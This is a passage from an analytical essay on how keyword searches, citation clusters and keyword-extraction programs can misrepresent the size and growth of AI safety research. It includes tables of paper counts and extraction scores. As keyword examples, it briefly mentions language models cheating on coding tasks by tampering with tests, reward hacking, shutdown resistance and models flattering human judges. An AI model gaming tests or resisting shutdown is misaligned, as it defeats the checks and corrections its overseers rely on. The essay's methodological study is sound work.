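| Term | Papers that used it in the intended sense | Examples of other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Vast majority | – |
| Resilience | Two thirds | Supply chains, the health of pigs |
| Reliability | More than half | Tunnel-boring machines |
| Safety | About half | Detecting whether workers wear helmets |
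| Security | About a third | Cybersecurity, food security |
| Bias | About a third | "Weights and biases" inside a model |

The row for bias includes only papers on unfair discrimination, which is NIST's main concern, though NIST's definition also allows for the technical sense. The study's summary describes the two senses as evenly split, but in the detailed results the technical sense accounts for nearly two thirds. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that highly cited papers may not be typical.

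If these papers are typical, though, a count of AI papers that mention safety is about twice as high as it should be. This wouldn't distort the trend if the irrelevant share stayed at half, but that share could easily rise as more factories and hospitals adopt AI. Some of the apparent growth in AI safety research would then be growth in the use of AI to make other things safer.

The study's evidence on conference keywords is more directly relevant to whether keywords keep pace. AAAI requires authors to choose keywords from an official list. In 2019 the list included only two of the study's terms, "explainability" and "security". AAAI added "interpretability", "privacy" and "robustness" in 2020, and "safety" only in 2021, along with "fairness" and three others. A map based on these keywords would therefore show safety research at AAAI starting in 2021, even if authors there had worked on it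 earlier.

### What changed when CSET added citation clusters

In a second study, *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) used the same 322,209 papers to find 18 citation clusters in which at least 25% of the papers contained one of the terms. They reviewed the titles of the most central papers in each cluster and judged all of them relevant to trustworthy AI. The clusters in which "safety" or "security" was the most frequent term were about testing neural networks and attacks on AI systems, rather than helmets or food.

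The clusters also included papers that the terms had missed. Depending on the cluster, 48% to 75% of the papers contained none of the 13 terms. Some of these may have little to do with trustworthiness, as Toney and Probasco acknowledge, but they share a problem or technique with papers on that topic.

A search may find a paper through a term that does not describe its main subject. "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" was the third most cited paper within the 18 clusters and belongs to the cluster on adversarial attacks, but "interpretable" is the only one of the 13 terms listed for it. An analyst who searched for "robustness" or "security" would have missed it.

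The most useful result for judging keyword trends is the change within three fast-growing clusters from around 2017. (Federated learning means training a model on data that stays on many separate devices.)

| Cluster | Share with a term, start | Share with a term, end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 25% | 57% | 2.3 |
| Federated learning | 24% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Explainable AI | 42% | 63% | 1.5 |

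If the cluster on adversarial attacks had grown tenfold, the number of its papers with one of the terms would have grown 23-fold. More than half of that growth would come from the rising use of the terms. This rise may reflect a real shift in research from breaking models to making them more robust, but researchers may also have adopted words that reviewers and funders liked. To find out, somebody would have to read a sample of early and late papers.

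The choice of clusters still depends on vocabulary, since Toney and Probasco used the terms to make it. A subject whose researchers mostly use other words would fall below the 25% threshold and be missed. CSET's earlier study of three safety areas set its first threshold at 5% and relied more on reading. The 18 clusters also include three on fooling face or iris recognition, which many AI safety researchers would leave out.

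Toney and Probasco also counted the clusters containing each term and found "safety" in 9,120 and "fairness" in 958. An analyst can therefore learn a good deal from "fairness" alone, but needs to read "safety" alongside other words.

### Two search phrases against a classifier

Query wording visibly affects yearly counts. The Scopus query by Azmi and colleagues required the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI", while the language-model tracker classified papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

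| Year | Scopus query, all venues | Classifier, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 9 |
| 2020 | 38 | 26 |
| 2021 | 47 | 31 |
| 2022 | 45 | 48 |
| 2023 | 86 | 101 |
| 2024 | 198 | 370 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the first count grew to 4.4 times its size and the second to 7.7 times. By 2024, the Scopus count was little more than half the count for three conferences, although Scopus covers thousands of journals and conferences and a complete count there should be much higher.

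The two columns also count mostly different papers. Azmi and colleagues list 17 papers from NeurIPS over all years and eight from the series that publishes ICML's proceedings. ICLR isn't in their list of sources with more than three papers. Even if each year's ICLR proceedings supplied three, their collection would have at most about 43 papers from these conferences for 2019 to 2024, while the classifier found 585.

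Different definitions of AI safety explain some of this gap of 542 papers. Interpretability and adversarial robustness make up 41% of the tracker's safety papers over all years, and some people would count neither as AI safety. If that share also holds for 2019 to 2024, excluding both topics would remove about 240 papers, or roughly 44% of the gap, and leave 345.

The other 56%, about 300 papers, must be missing mainly because either they use neither phrase or Scopus hadn't indexed them yet. NeurIPS 2024 took place in December, and Azmi and colleagues collected their data the following June, so indexing delays could matter for that year, but they can't explain much of the gap in earlier years. The tracker's data are public, so anyone could test this directly in an hour or two by searching the 585 titles and abstracts for the two phrases and counting how many contain neither.

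A narrow query can also distort the trend. A search for "AI safety" doesn't match "safe reinforcement learning", "language model safety" or "alignment", so the count depends on how many authors use the field's name as well as how many work in it. If the name becomes more popular, the count rises faster than the amount of research.

Changes in vocabulary also affect search queries. The list of AI search terms that Dunham and colleagues tested did worse on older papers. Because such a list misses more of the older work, it exaggerates growth up to the year it was written. After that year it should gradually start to understate growth, as new terms appear that aren't on it, although Dunham and colleagues didn't test the list on later papers.

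### How fast the terms change

Recent studies suggest that AI's vocabulary changes quickly. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which describes a system for following new AI papers, reports up to 408 new topics in a month. The median topic takes eight months to reach its peak share of papers, then loses half of that share within a month. The overall variety of topics hardly changes, however. The entropy of the distribution of papers across topics stays at about 7.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 240 topics.

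The sudden fall after the peak is probably partly a statistical effect. A topic that averages two papers a month will occasionally have five by chance, and that month may be its peak. The next month it will probably have two or fewer, even if interest is steady. Some of the 408 new topics may be new names for old ones.

The eight-month rise is still a problem for keyword maps. Even an accepted NeurIPS paper takes about seven months to appear, so a map of published papers would first show a typical topic around its peak or later.

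Two other studies from 2026 cover longer periods:

- Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025, looking for early signs of emerging topics. They recommend monitoring five topics up to 2028, including agentic AI and models that spend more computation on reasoning. Only later papers can show whether these signs were reliable.
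- *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It groups papers by their text, on the grounds that bibliographic records make it hard to see how themes evolve, and finds that safety research is growing.

Neither these studies nor *Paper Espresso* measures how often AI safety authors change their keywords. OpenReview's submission forms would be a good place to start. A researcher could calculate what share of each year's keywords had not appeared in any earlier safety paper, then read some of the papers to see how many of the new keywords described new ideas.

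### When a new word is a new topic

Defenders of keyword maps can reply that the change in vocabulary is itself the trend to be mapped, and that a fixed list of categories would hide it. In Rip and Courtial's 1984 view, authors choose words that will attract readers, so a field that replaces one term with another has changed what it finds interesting.

The strongest support comes from research on training language models. Within reinforcement learning, *Paper Espresso* found that the keyword "RLHF" gave way to "GRPO" and "RLVR". RLHF trains a model from human preferences, as in Christiano and colleagues' paper. In RLVR, a program checks whether an answer is correct, as it can for many mathematics problems. GRPO is a training algorithm often used with RLVR. The safety problems differ, since a model might learn to flatter a human judge but would have to exploit a bug to fool a program. Here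 the new keywords mark new research, and a classifier with a single "training methods" category would have missed the change.

A keyword map can mislead when researchers start using a new name for the same topic. Suppose that papers with the keyword "interruptibility" fall from 20 a year to five, while papers with the keyword "shutdown resistance" rise from none to 25. The map shows one topic shrinking and another emerging. If both keywords refer to the same question, research on it has grown by half, from 20 papers a year to 30. A funder who relied on the map might give money to revive a topic that was already growing.

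The reply also fails when more authors start using a word for work they were already doing, which may have happened in the cluster on adversarial attacks. It doesn't apply to papers like the one by Christiano and colleagues, which no search for the field's name would find.

Analysts can often tell a new topic from a new name for an old one by checking references. If papers on shutdown resistance mostly cite earlier work on interruptibility, "shutdown resistance" is probably a new name for the same topic. If they mostly cite other papers, the topic is more likely to be new, although some authors may not cite the older work because they don't know it.

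Courtial's emphasis on links suggests another test for papers without usable references: comparing the keywords that accompany each name. For AI safety, the analyst should first remove "language models" and similar terms, which now accompany so many topics that a renamed topic would seem to have changed even if its research question had not. When the two tests disagree, reading 20 abstracts under each name would usually settle the matter in an afternoon.

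## Whether the missing keywords can be supplied

An analyst can try to fill empty keyword fields before drawing the map. Sometimes the authors chose keywords that the database lacks, and the analyst only has to find them. Otherwise, a program has to guess what the authors might have chosen. Finding existing keywords is much safer than guessing, but many papers have none.

### Finding keywords that authors chose

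Many authors on arXiv print keywords near the abstract. A program can convert the PDF to text, look for a heading such as "Keywords" on the first page and split the list that follows. *KeyBench* (2026) scraped keywords this way for a public dataset, released in July. The dataset covers 117,877 papers, about 4% of those on arXiv, and many records lack some fields.

*KeyBench* uses the scraped keywords as the correct answers in a prediction task. A program gets a paper's title, its abstract and sentences from later papers that cite it, and has to predict the keywords. The three baselines are keywords from VitaLITy (a tool for exploring research literature), topics from Semantic Scholar, and a chatbot. The dataset's description omits their scores, which are left to a draft paper still under review. For someone mapping AI safety, *KeyBench* is already useful as a source of keywords, and it comes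 with code for scraping more.

Scraping fails when software misreads the PDF. *ExpertSeer* (2015), which describes a system for finding experts, searched 10,000 titles and abstracts from a digital library for known phrases. Fewer than 4% of the papers had no matches, and in a sample of 100 such papers the software had misread 74, often leaving the title or abstract almost empty. That suggests a failure rate of up to about 3%. Newer software should do better, but this check would miss smaller errors, such as two keywords run together.

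Scraping also can't help with papers that have no printed keywords, such as those that follow the NeurIPS template. The analyst can fill some of these gaps from OpenReview, where submission forms have a keyword field. This involves downloading the public submissions, matching them to preprints by title and authors, and copying the keywords across. ICLR also publishes the submissions it rejects, so this can recover keywords for some papers that otherwise exist only as preprints.

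The keywords on OpenReview are the authors' own, so most errors will come from matching preprints to their OpenReview records when titles have changed between versions. The dates also need care, because NeurIPS moved to OpenReview only in 2021 and keywords from its papers would suddenly appear on the map that year, much as abstracts did in Web of Science in 1991.

### Extracting phrases from the abstract

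If the authors' keywords can't be found, a program can pick out phrases from the title and abstract. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas (2019), in *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction*, describe dozens of ways to do this. The usual baseline is TF-IDF, which favours phrases that are frequent in one document but rare in the rest of the collection:

score = f × log₂(N / (1 + n)),

where f is the number of times the phrase occurs in the document, N is the number of documents, and n is the number that contain the phrase.

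Suppose one abstract in a collection of 200 contains "reward hacking" three times and "model" six times. If 19 of the abstracts contain "reward hacking", its TF-IDF score is 3 × log₂(200 / 20), or about 10. If 159 contain "model", its score is 6 × log₂(200 / 160), or about 1.9. So the program ranks the more specific phrase higher, although it appears less often in the abstract. But, like VOSviewer's relevance filter, TF-IDF gives "language model" a low score when nearly every abstract contains the phrase.

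TextRank needs only the document itself. It keeps the nouns and adjectives and links those that occur within a few words of each other. It gives every word the same starting score, then repeatedly distributes each word's score among the words linked to it, so words with well-connected neighbours score highest. It then builds phrases from the top-scoring words. Google's PageRank uses the same calculation on links between web pages.

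KeyBERT uses a small language model to convert the abstract and each candidate phrase into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then picks the phrases whose numbers are most similar to the abstract's. An optional setting penalises phrases that resemble ones already chosen, which prevents a list of near-synonyms.

Zhang, Hu and Quan (2024), in *NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers*, made an early attempt to supply missing keywords in a real collection. They built CyLit, a searchable collection of Scopus papers on cyber risk. They gathered the author keywords from papers that had them and standardised the spelling to create a library of 38,043 terms. For each paper without keywords, KeyBERT extracted candidate phrases from the abstract, and the program kept only those already in the library.

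The library filters out junk such as half-sentences and keeps the supplied keywords consistent with the authors' own, but it also excludes any term that no author in the collection has listed as a keyword. Zhang and colleagues considered the library representative provided that papers with keywords far outnumber those without. That condition may hold for cyber risk in Scopus, but it is unlikely to hold for recent AI safety preprints, where the newest terms could appear only in papers without keywords.

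They sorted the library into 30 clusters and compared these with the categories that three human surveys had assigned to 36 papers. The clusters matched the surveys well on large topics, such as malware detection, but couldn't separate the smaller topics within healthcare. One cluster, "Miscellaneous Terms", covered 35% of the collection's papers. The comparison tested the clusters, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the supplied keywords were.

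### Scoring a program against the authors

The usual test compares a program's keywords with the authors'. Take a paper about language models that cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests:

| Authors' keywords | Program's keywords | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| reward hacking | reward hacking | Yes |
| reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | Yes |
| language models | large language models | No |
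| AI safety | – | No |
| alignment | – | No |
| – | unit tests | No |

Two of the program's four keywords match, so precision is 0.5. They cover two of the authors' five, so recall is 0.4, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44. If "large language models" counts as a match for "language models", precision rises to 0.75, recall to 0.6 and F1 to 0.67. "Unit tests" is an error under either rule, although it describes the paper well.

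Exact matching therefore understates how many of a program's keywords are useful. *KPEval* (2023) instead proposes measuring how similar two phrases are in meaning. However, *Automated Keyword Generation Using LLMs in a High-Volume Data Virtualization Service* (2026) warns that even unrelated scientific terms can look quite similar on such measures, so it also scores each set of generated keywords against the correct keywords for other items. If the generated keywords average 0.70 against the correct keywords for their own items and 0.60 against those for other items, the program has done only a little better than chance.

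A bigger problem for extraction is that, as in the petroleum study, many author keywords never appear in the abstract. Houbre, Boudin and Daille (2026), in *Evaluating the Homogeneity of Keyphrase Prediction Models*, give figures for 20,000 computer science papers:

| Author keywords | Share |
|---|---|
| Appear word for word in the title or abstract | 58.4% |
| All words appear, but not together | 10.8% |
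| Some of the words appear | 17.2% |
| None of the words appear | 13.6% |

A program that copies phrases word for word can therefore reach a recall of at most 58%. Even if it made no mistakes, its F1 could not exceed about 0.74.

Authors often choose keywords that they expect readers to search for, so they name the broad field, which an abstract written for specialists doesn't need to mention. *BibRank* (2023) gives the example of a paper on analysing Chinese sentences that has the keyword "semi-supervised learning" but never mentions it in the abstract. Such omissions would be a particular problem for a map of AI safety, because "AI safety" and "alignment" are the sort of terms that a technical abstract can leave out.

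Authors' keywords aren't a perfect standard either. Experts who rated several sets of keywords for *BibRank* gave some of their lowest scores to the reference answers, which one expert found too general.

### What language models achieve

In principle, a language model can supply words that the abstract lacks, but an early test on arXiv went badly. In 2023, Würsch, Kucharavy and colleagues ran a range of extractors on the full text of preprints from eight computer science listings (*LLM-Based Entity Extraction Is Not for Cybersecurity*). If the extracted terms were good, those from security papers should have grouped apart from those from, say, computational linguistics papers, but in most cases they didn't.

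The result applies to the small models of the time, which had 110 million to 350 million parameters. Most were trained to extract terms from general text such as news stories. Several also returned nearly 100 terms per paper, and a list that long will contain many words that could appear in any field.

Later models do better, but their scores are still low. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Extract Keywords?*, Ben Mansour, Rahimi and Alrahabi (2025) tested nine language models and several older methods on 4,700 articles from HAL, a French open archive. The table below shows some of their results for titles and abstracts together. In the last column, a keyword counts as correct if it is within four single-character edits of the authors' version.

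| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.132 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.130 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.210 |
| GPT-4o | 0.075 | 0.222 | 0.108 | 0.155 |
| PositionRank | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.080 | 0.123 |
| KeyBERT | 0.058 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.158 |
| TextRank | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

The best language model scored about twice as high as PositionRank, the best older method, which is related to TextRank and favours words near the start of a text. But the model recovered only a quarter of the authors' keywords. *Keyword Extraction*, an online textbook chapter, puts typical agreement between extracted and author keywords at 30% to 50% but cites no source. That range looks optimistic if agreement means an exact match.

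The last column isn't a reliable correction, because four edits can turn "bias" into "risk" but not "neural networks" into "deep neural networks". KeyBERT's score more than doubles, perhaps because many of its keywords are short.

The language models were also limited by Ben Mansour and colleagues' instruction to extract only keywords present in the text. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably return fewer irrelevant terms. But even a model that interpreted abstracts perfectly couldn't determine whether the authors wrote "LLMs" or "large language models" as a keyword.

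Models can learn authors' keyword habits from examples. Boudin and Aizawa (2025), in *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation*, reviewed 52 papers, most of which proposed models trained on author keywords. On the standard computer science test, the best F1 was 0.453 for keywords that appear in the text and 0.112 for those that don't. They suspect that strict matching partly explains the second figure, because authors can word a term in more ways when it isn't in the abstract. They also found that many studies tidied up the authors' keywords before scoring, which could raise scores by two or three points.

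Several results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (2026) reports that models do better when the prompt includes a few worked examples. In *Automated Keyword Generation Using LLMs in a High-Volume Data Virtualization Service*, keywords generated by language models matched the correct ones more closely than phrases copied from the same text did, although the keywords were for datasets rather than papers. OpenAlex's test of its new keywords also suggests that most machine-generated keywords describe their papers correctly. Exact-match scores can still be low, because many more keywords fit a paper than the five or so its authors list.

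Cost is much less of an obstacle than it was. Boudin and Aizawa called it prohibitively expensive to generate keywords with language models for a vast collection, but OpenAlex has since done it for most of its catalogue.

### Using a database's topics instead

An analyst can avoid generating keywords by using the topics a database has already assigned. Everyone who uses the database gets the same labels, and synonyms cause little trouble. The main drawback is that a list of topics covering all of science has few that fit any one field. *Construction of a Battery Research Knowledge Graph using a Global Open Catalog* (2026) found OpenAlex's older subject labels too coarse to tell battery researchers apart, and added keywords from titles and abstracts. AI safety is a much smaller field, so the problem is likely to be worse there, and a map could put most of its papers under two or three labels.

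A language model can assign terms from a standard vocabulary, but it needs information about which terms are allowed. In *Constraint-Driven Small Language Models Based on Agent and OpenAlex Knowledge Graph* (2025), two general models given only a prompt reached an F1 of just 8% or 9% on standardised academic concepts. A small model trained for the task reached 28%, and a complete multi-stage system with constraints on its output reached 97%. For a field map, the analyst could put the allowed terms in the prompt, but this comes close to classifying papers into fixed topics and loses the main advantage of keywords, which is that new terms can appear without anyone planning for them.

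### A false break in the trend

Using a program to add keywords only to papers that lack them leaves the authors' keywords unchanged, but it can create trends that don't exist. Suppose 20 papers are written about reward hacking every year. Authors list "reward hacking" as a keyword on 60% of these papers, while a program lists it on 90%, because it picks up the phrase whenever the abstract contains it. In the first year, all the papers have author keywords, so the keyword appears on 12 of them. In the second year, half are preprints without keywords, which the program labels, so the count rises to 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.9 = 15. The map shows 25% growth, although the number of papers about reward hacking hasn't changed.

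The break can just as easily be in the opposite direction if the program misses terms that authors prefer. If the program also lists more keywords per paper than authors do, the preprints will dominate the map's links under full counting.

The simplest solution is to use one program, with the same settings, to assign keywords to every paper, including those that have author keywords, and to use only its output for trends. The authors' keywords can go on a separate map for comparison. The analyst should also record the program's version. OpenAlex's current keywords are much more accurate than its previous ones, so comparing an old download with a new one could make every field appear to change at once.

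Using one program doesn't guarantee consistent terms, though. Houbre and colleagues had GPT-4o reword abstracts without changing their meaning, then checked whether keyword programs gave both versions the same keywords. Only 57.6% of the distinct keywords that the most consistent program produced for a pair were common to both versions. TF-IDF scored 49.3%, higher than seven of the eight trained models. Today's general models may be more consistent than these specialised ones, but a shift in how authors phrase their abstracts could still change the machine keywords. An analyst would have to merge synonyms afterwards, as with author keywords.

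### Hiding the keywords and rebuilding the map

None of these scores reveals whether a map made from supplied keywords would mislead a funder. A program could miss half the authors' keywords and still put the topics in the right order. A researcher could test this directly on AI safety papers whose keywords are known:

1. Collect several hundred published papers with author keywords, and as many unpublished preprints with keywords in the PDF or on OpenReview.
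2. Hide the keywords and have a program generate new ones from each title and abstract.
3. Make one map from the authors' keywords and another from the program's, with the same thesaurus, threshold and resolution.
4. Compare each topic's share of papers, the ranking of the topics, and which papers end up in the same cluster.
5. Repeat the comparison separately for published papers and preprints.

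It would be best to test the language model on papers that appeared after its training data ends. Boudin and Aizawa point out that the training data may otherwise include the test papers, and the model might reproduce memorized keywords instead of inferring them.

The last step matters because errors can cancel out. In this invented example, the overall share of a topic is exactly right:

| | Papers | On the topic, by authors' keywords | On the topic, by program's keywords |
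|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 400 | 60 (15%) | 80 (20%) |
| Preprints | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 (25%) |
| All papers | 800 | 180 (22.5%) | 180 (22.5%) |

The program makes the difference between preprints and published papers look only a third as large as it is. If preprints later became more common, the program would also understate the topic's growth.

Two maps made with author keywords from random halves of the same papers would show how much difference to expect by chance. If the program's map differs from the authors' map no more than the halves differ from each other, the supplied keywords are good enough for that purpose. Shuffling the keyword lists between papers works as a baseline for individual papers but not for maps, because it leaves every keyword's total and every co-occurrence unchanged. The shuffled map would match the authors' map exactly, even though nearly every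 paper had the wrong keywords.

A variation would test for false breaks in the trend. The researcher hides the keywords only on papers from the latest two years, has the program fill them in, and plots the trend. If the trend jumps where the program's keywords begin, but not when plotted with the authors' own keywords, the program must have caused the jump.

### Papers whose authors never chose keywords

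The test works only on papers with known keywords, but the repair is meant for papers that have none. If those papers use newer terms or have less informative abstracts, the program may do worse on them, and the test wouldn't detect it. Existing studies have the same limitation. Ben Mansour and colleagues started with about 12,000 records, removed duplicates, and then dropped about 6,000 that had no keywords or no abstract. *Enhancing Unsupervised Keyword Extraction in Academic Papers through Integrating Highlights with Abstract* (2026) kept only papers with three to six keywords.

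The closest substitute is a set of papers whose only keywords are on OpenReview. A program's results on these papers would be better evidence of how well it handles technical AI safety work than its results on journal articles. The set would still leave out company reports and theoretical papers that nobody submitted to a conference.

For preprints without keywords, a researcher could pick 100 and ask their authors to choose keywords now. Some wouldn't reply, and others might pick terms that became popular only after they wrote the paper. Asking other people to choose would be easier but would make the extraction programs look better than they are. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Keyphrase Extraction Models* (2020) found that readers' keywords were the least likely to be missing from the text, apparently because readers tend to copy phrases from it. It may be more useful to show readers a program's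 keywords and ask whether each one is accurate and whether anything important is missing. That wouldn't show what the authors would have chosen, but a funder mainly needs to know what the papers are about.
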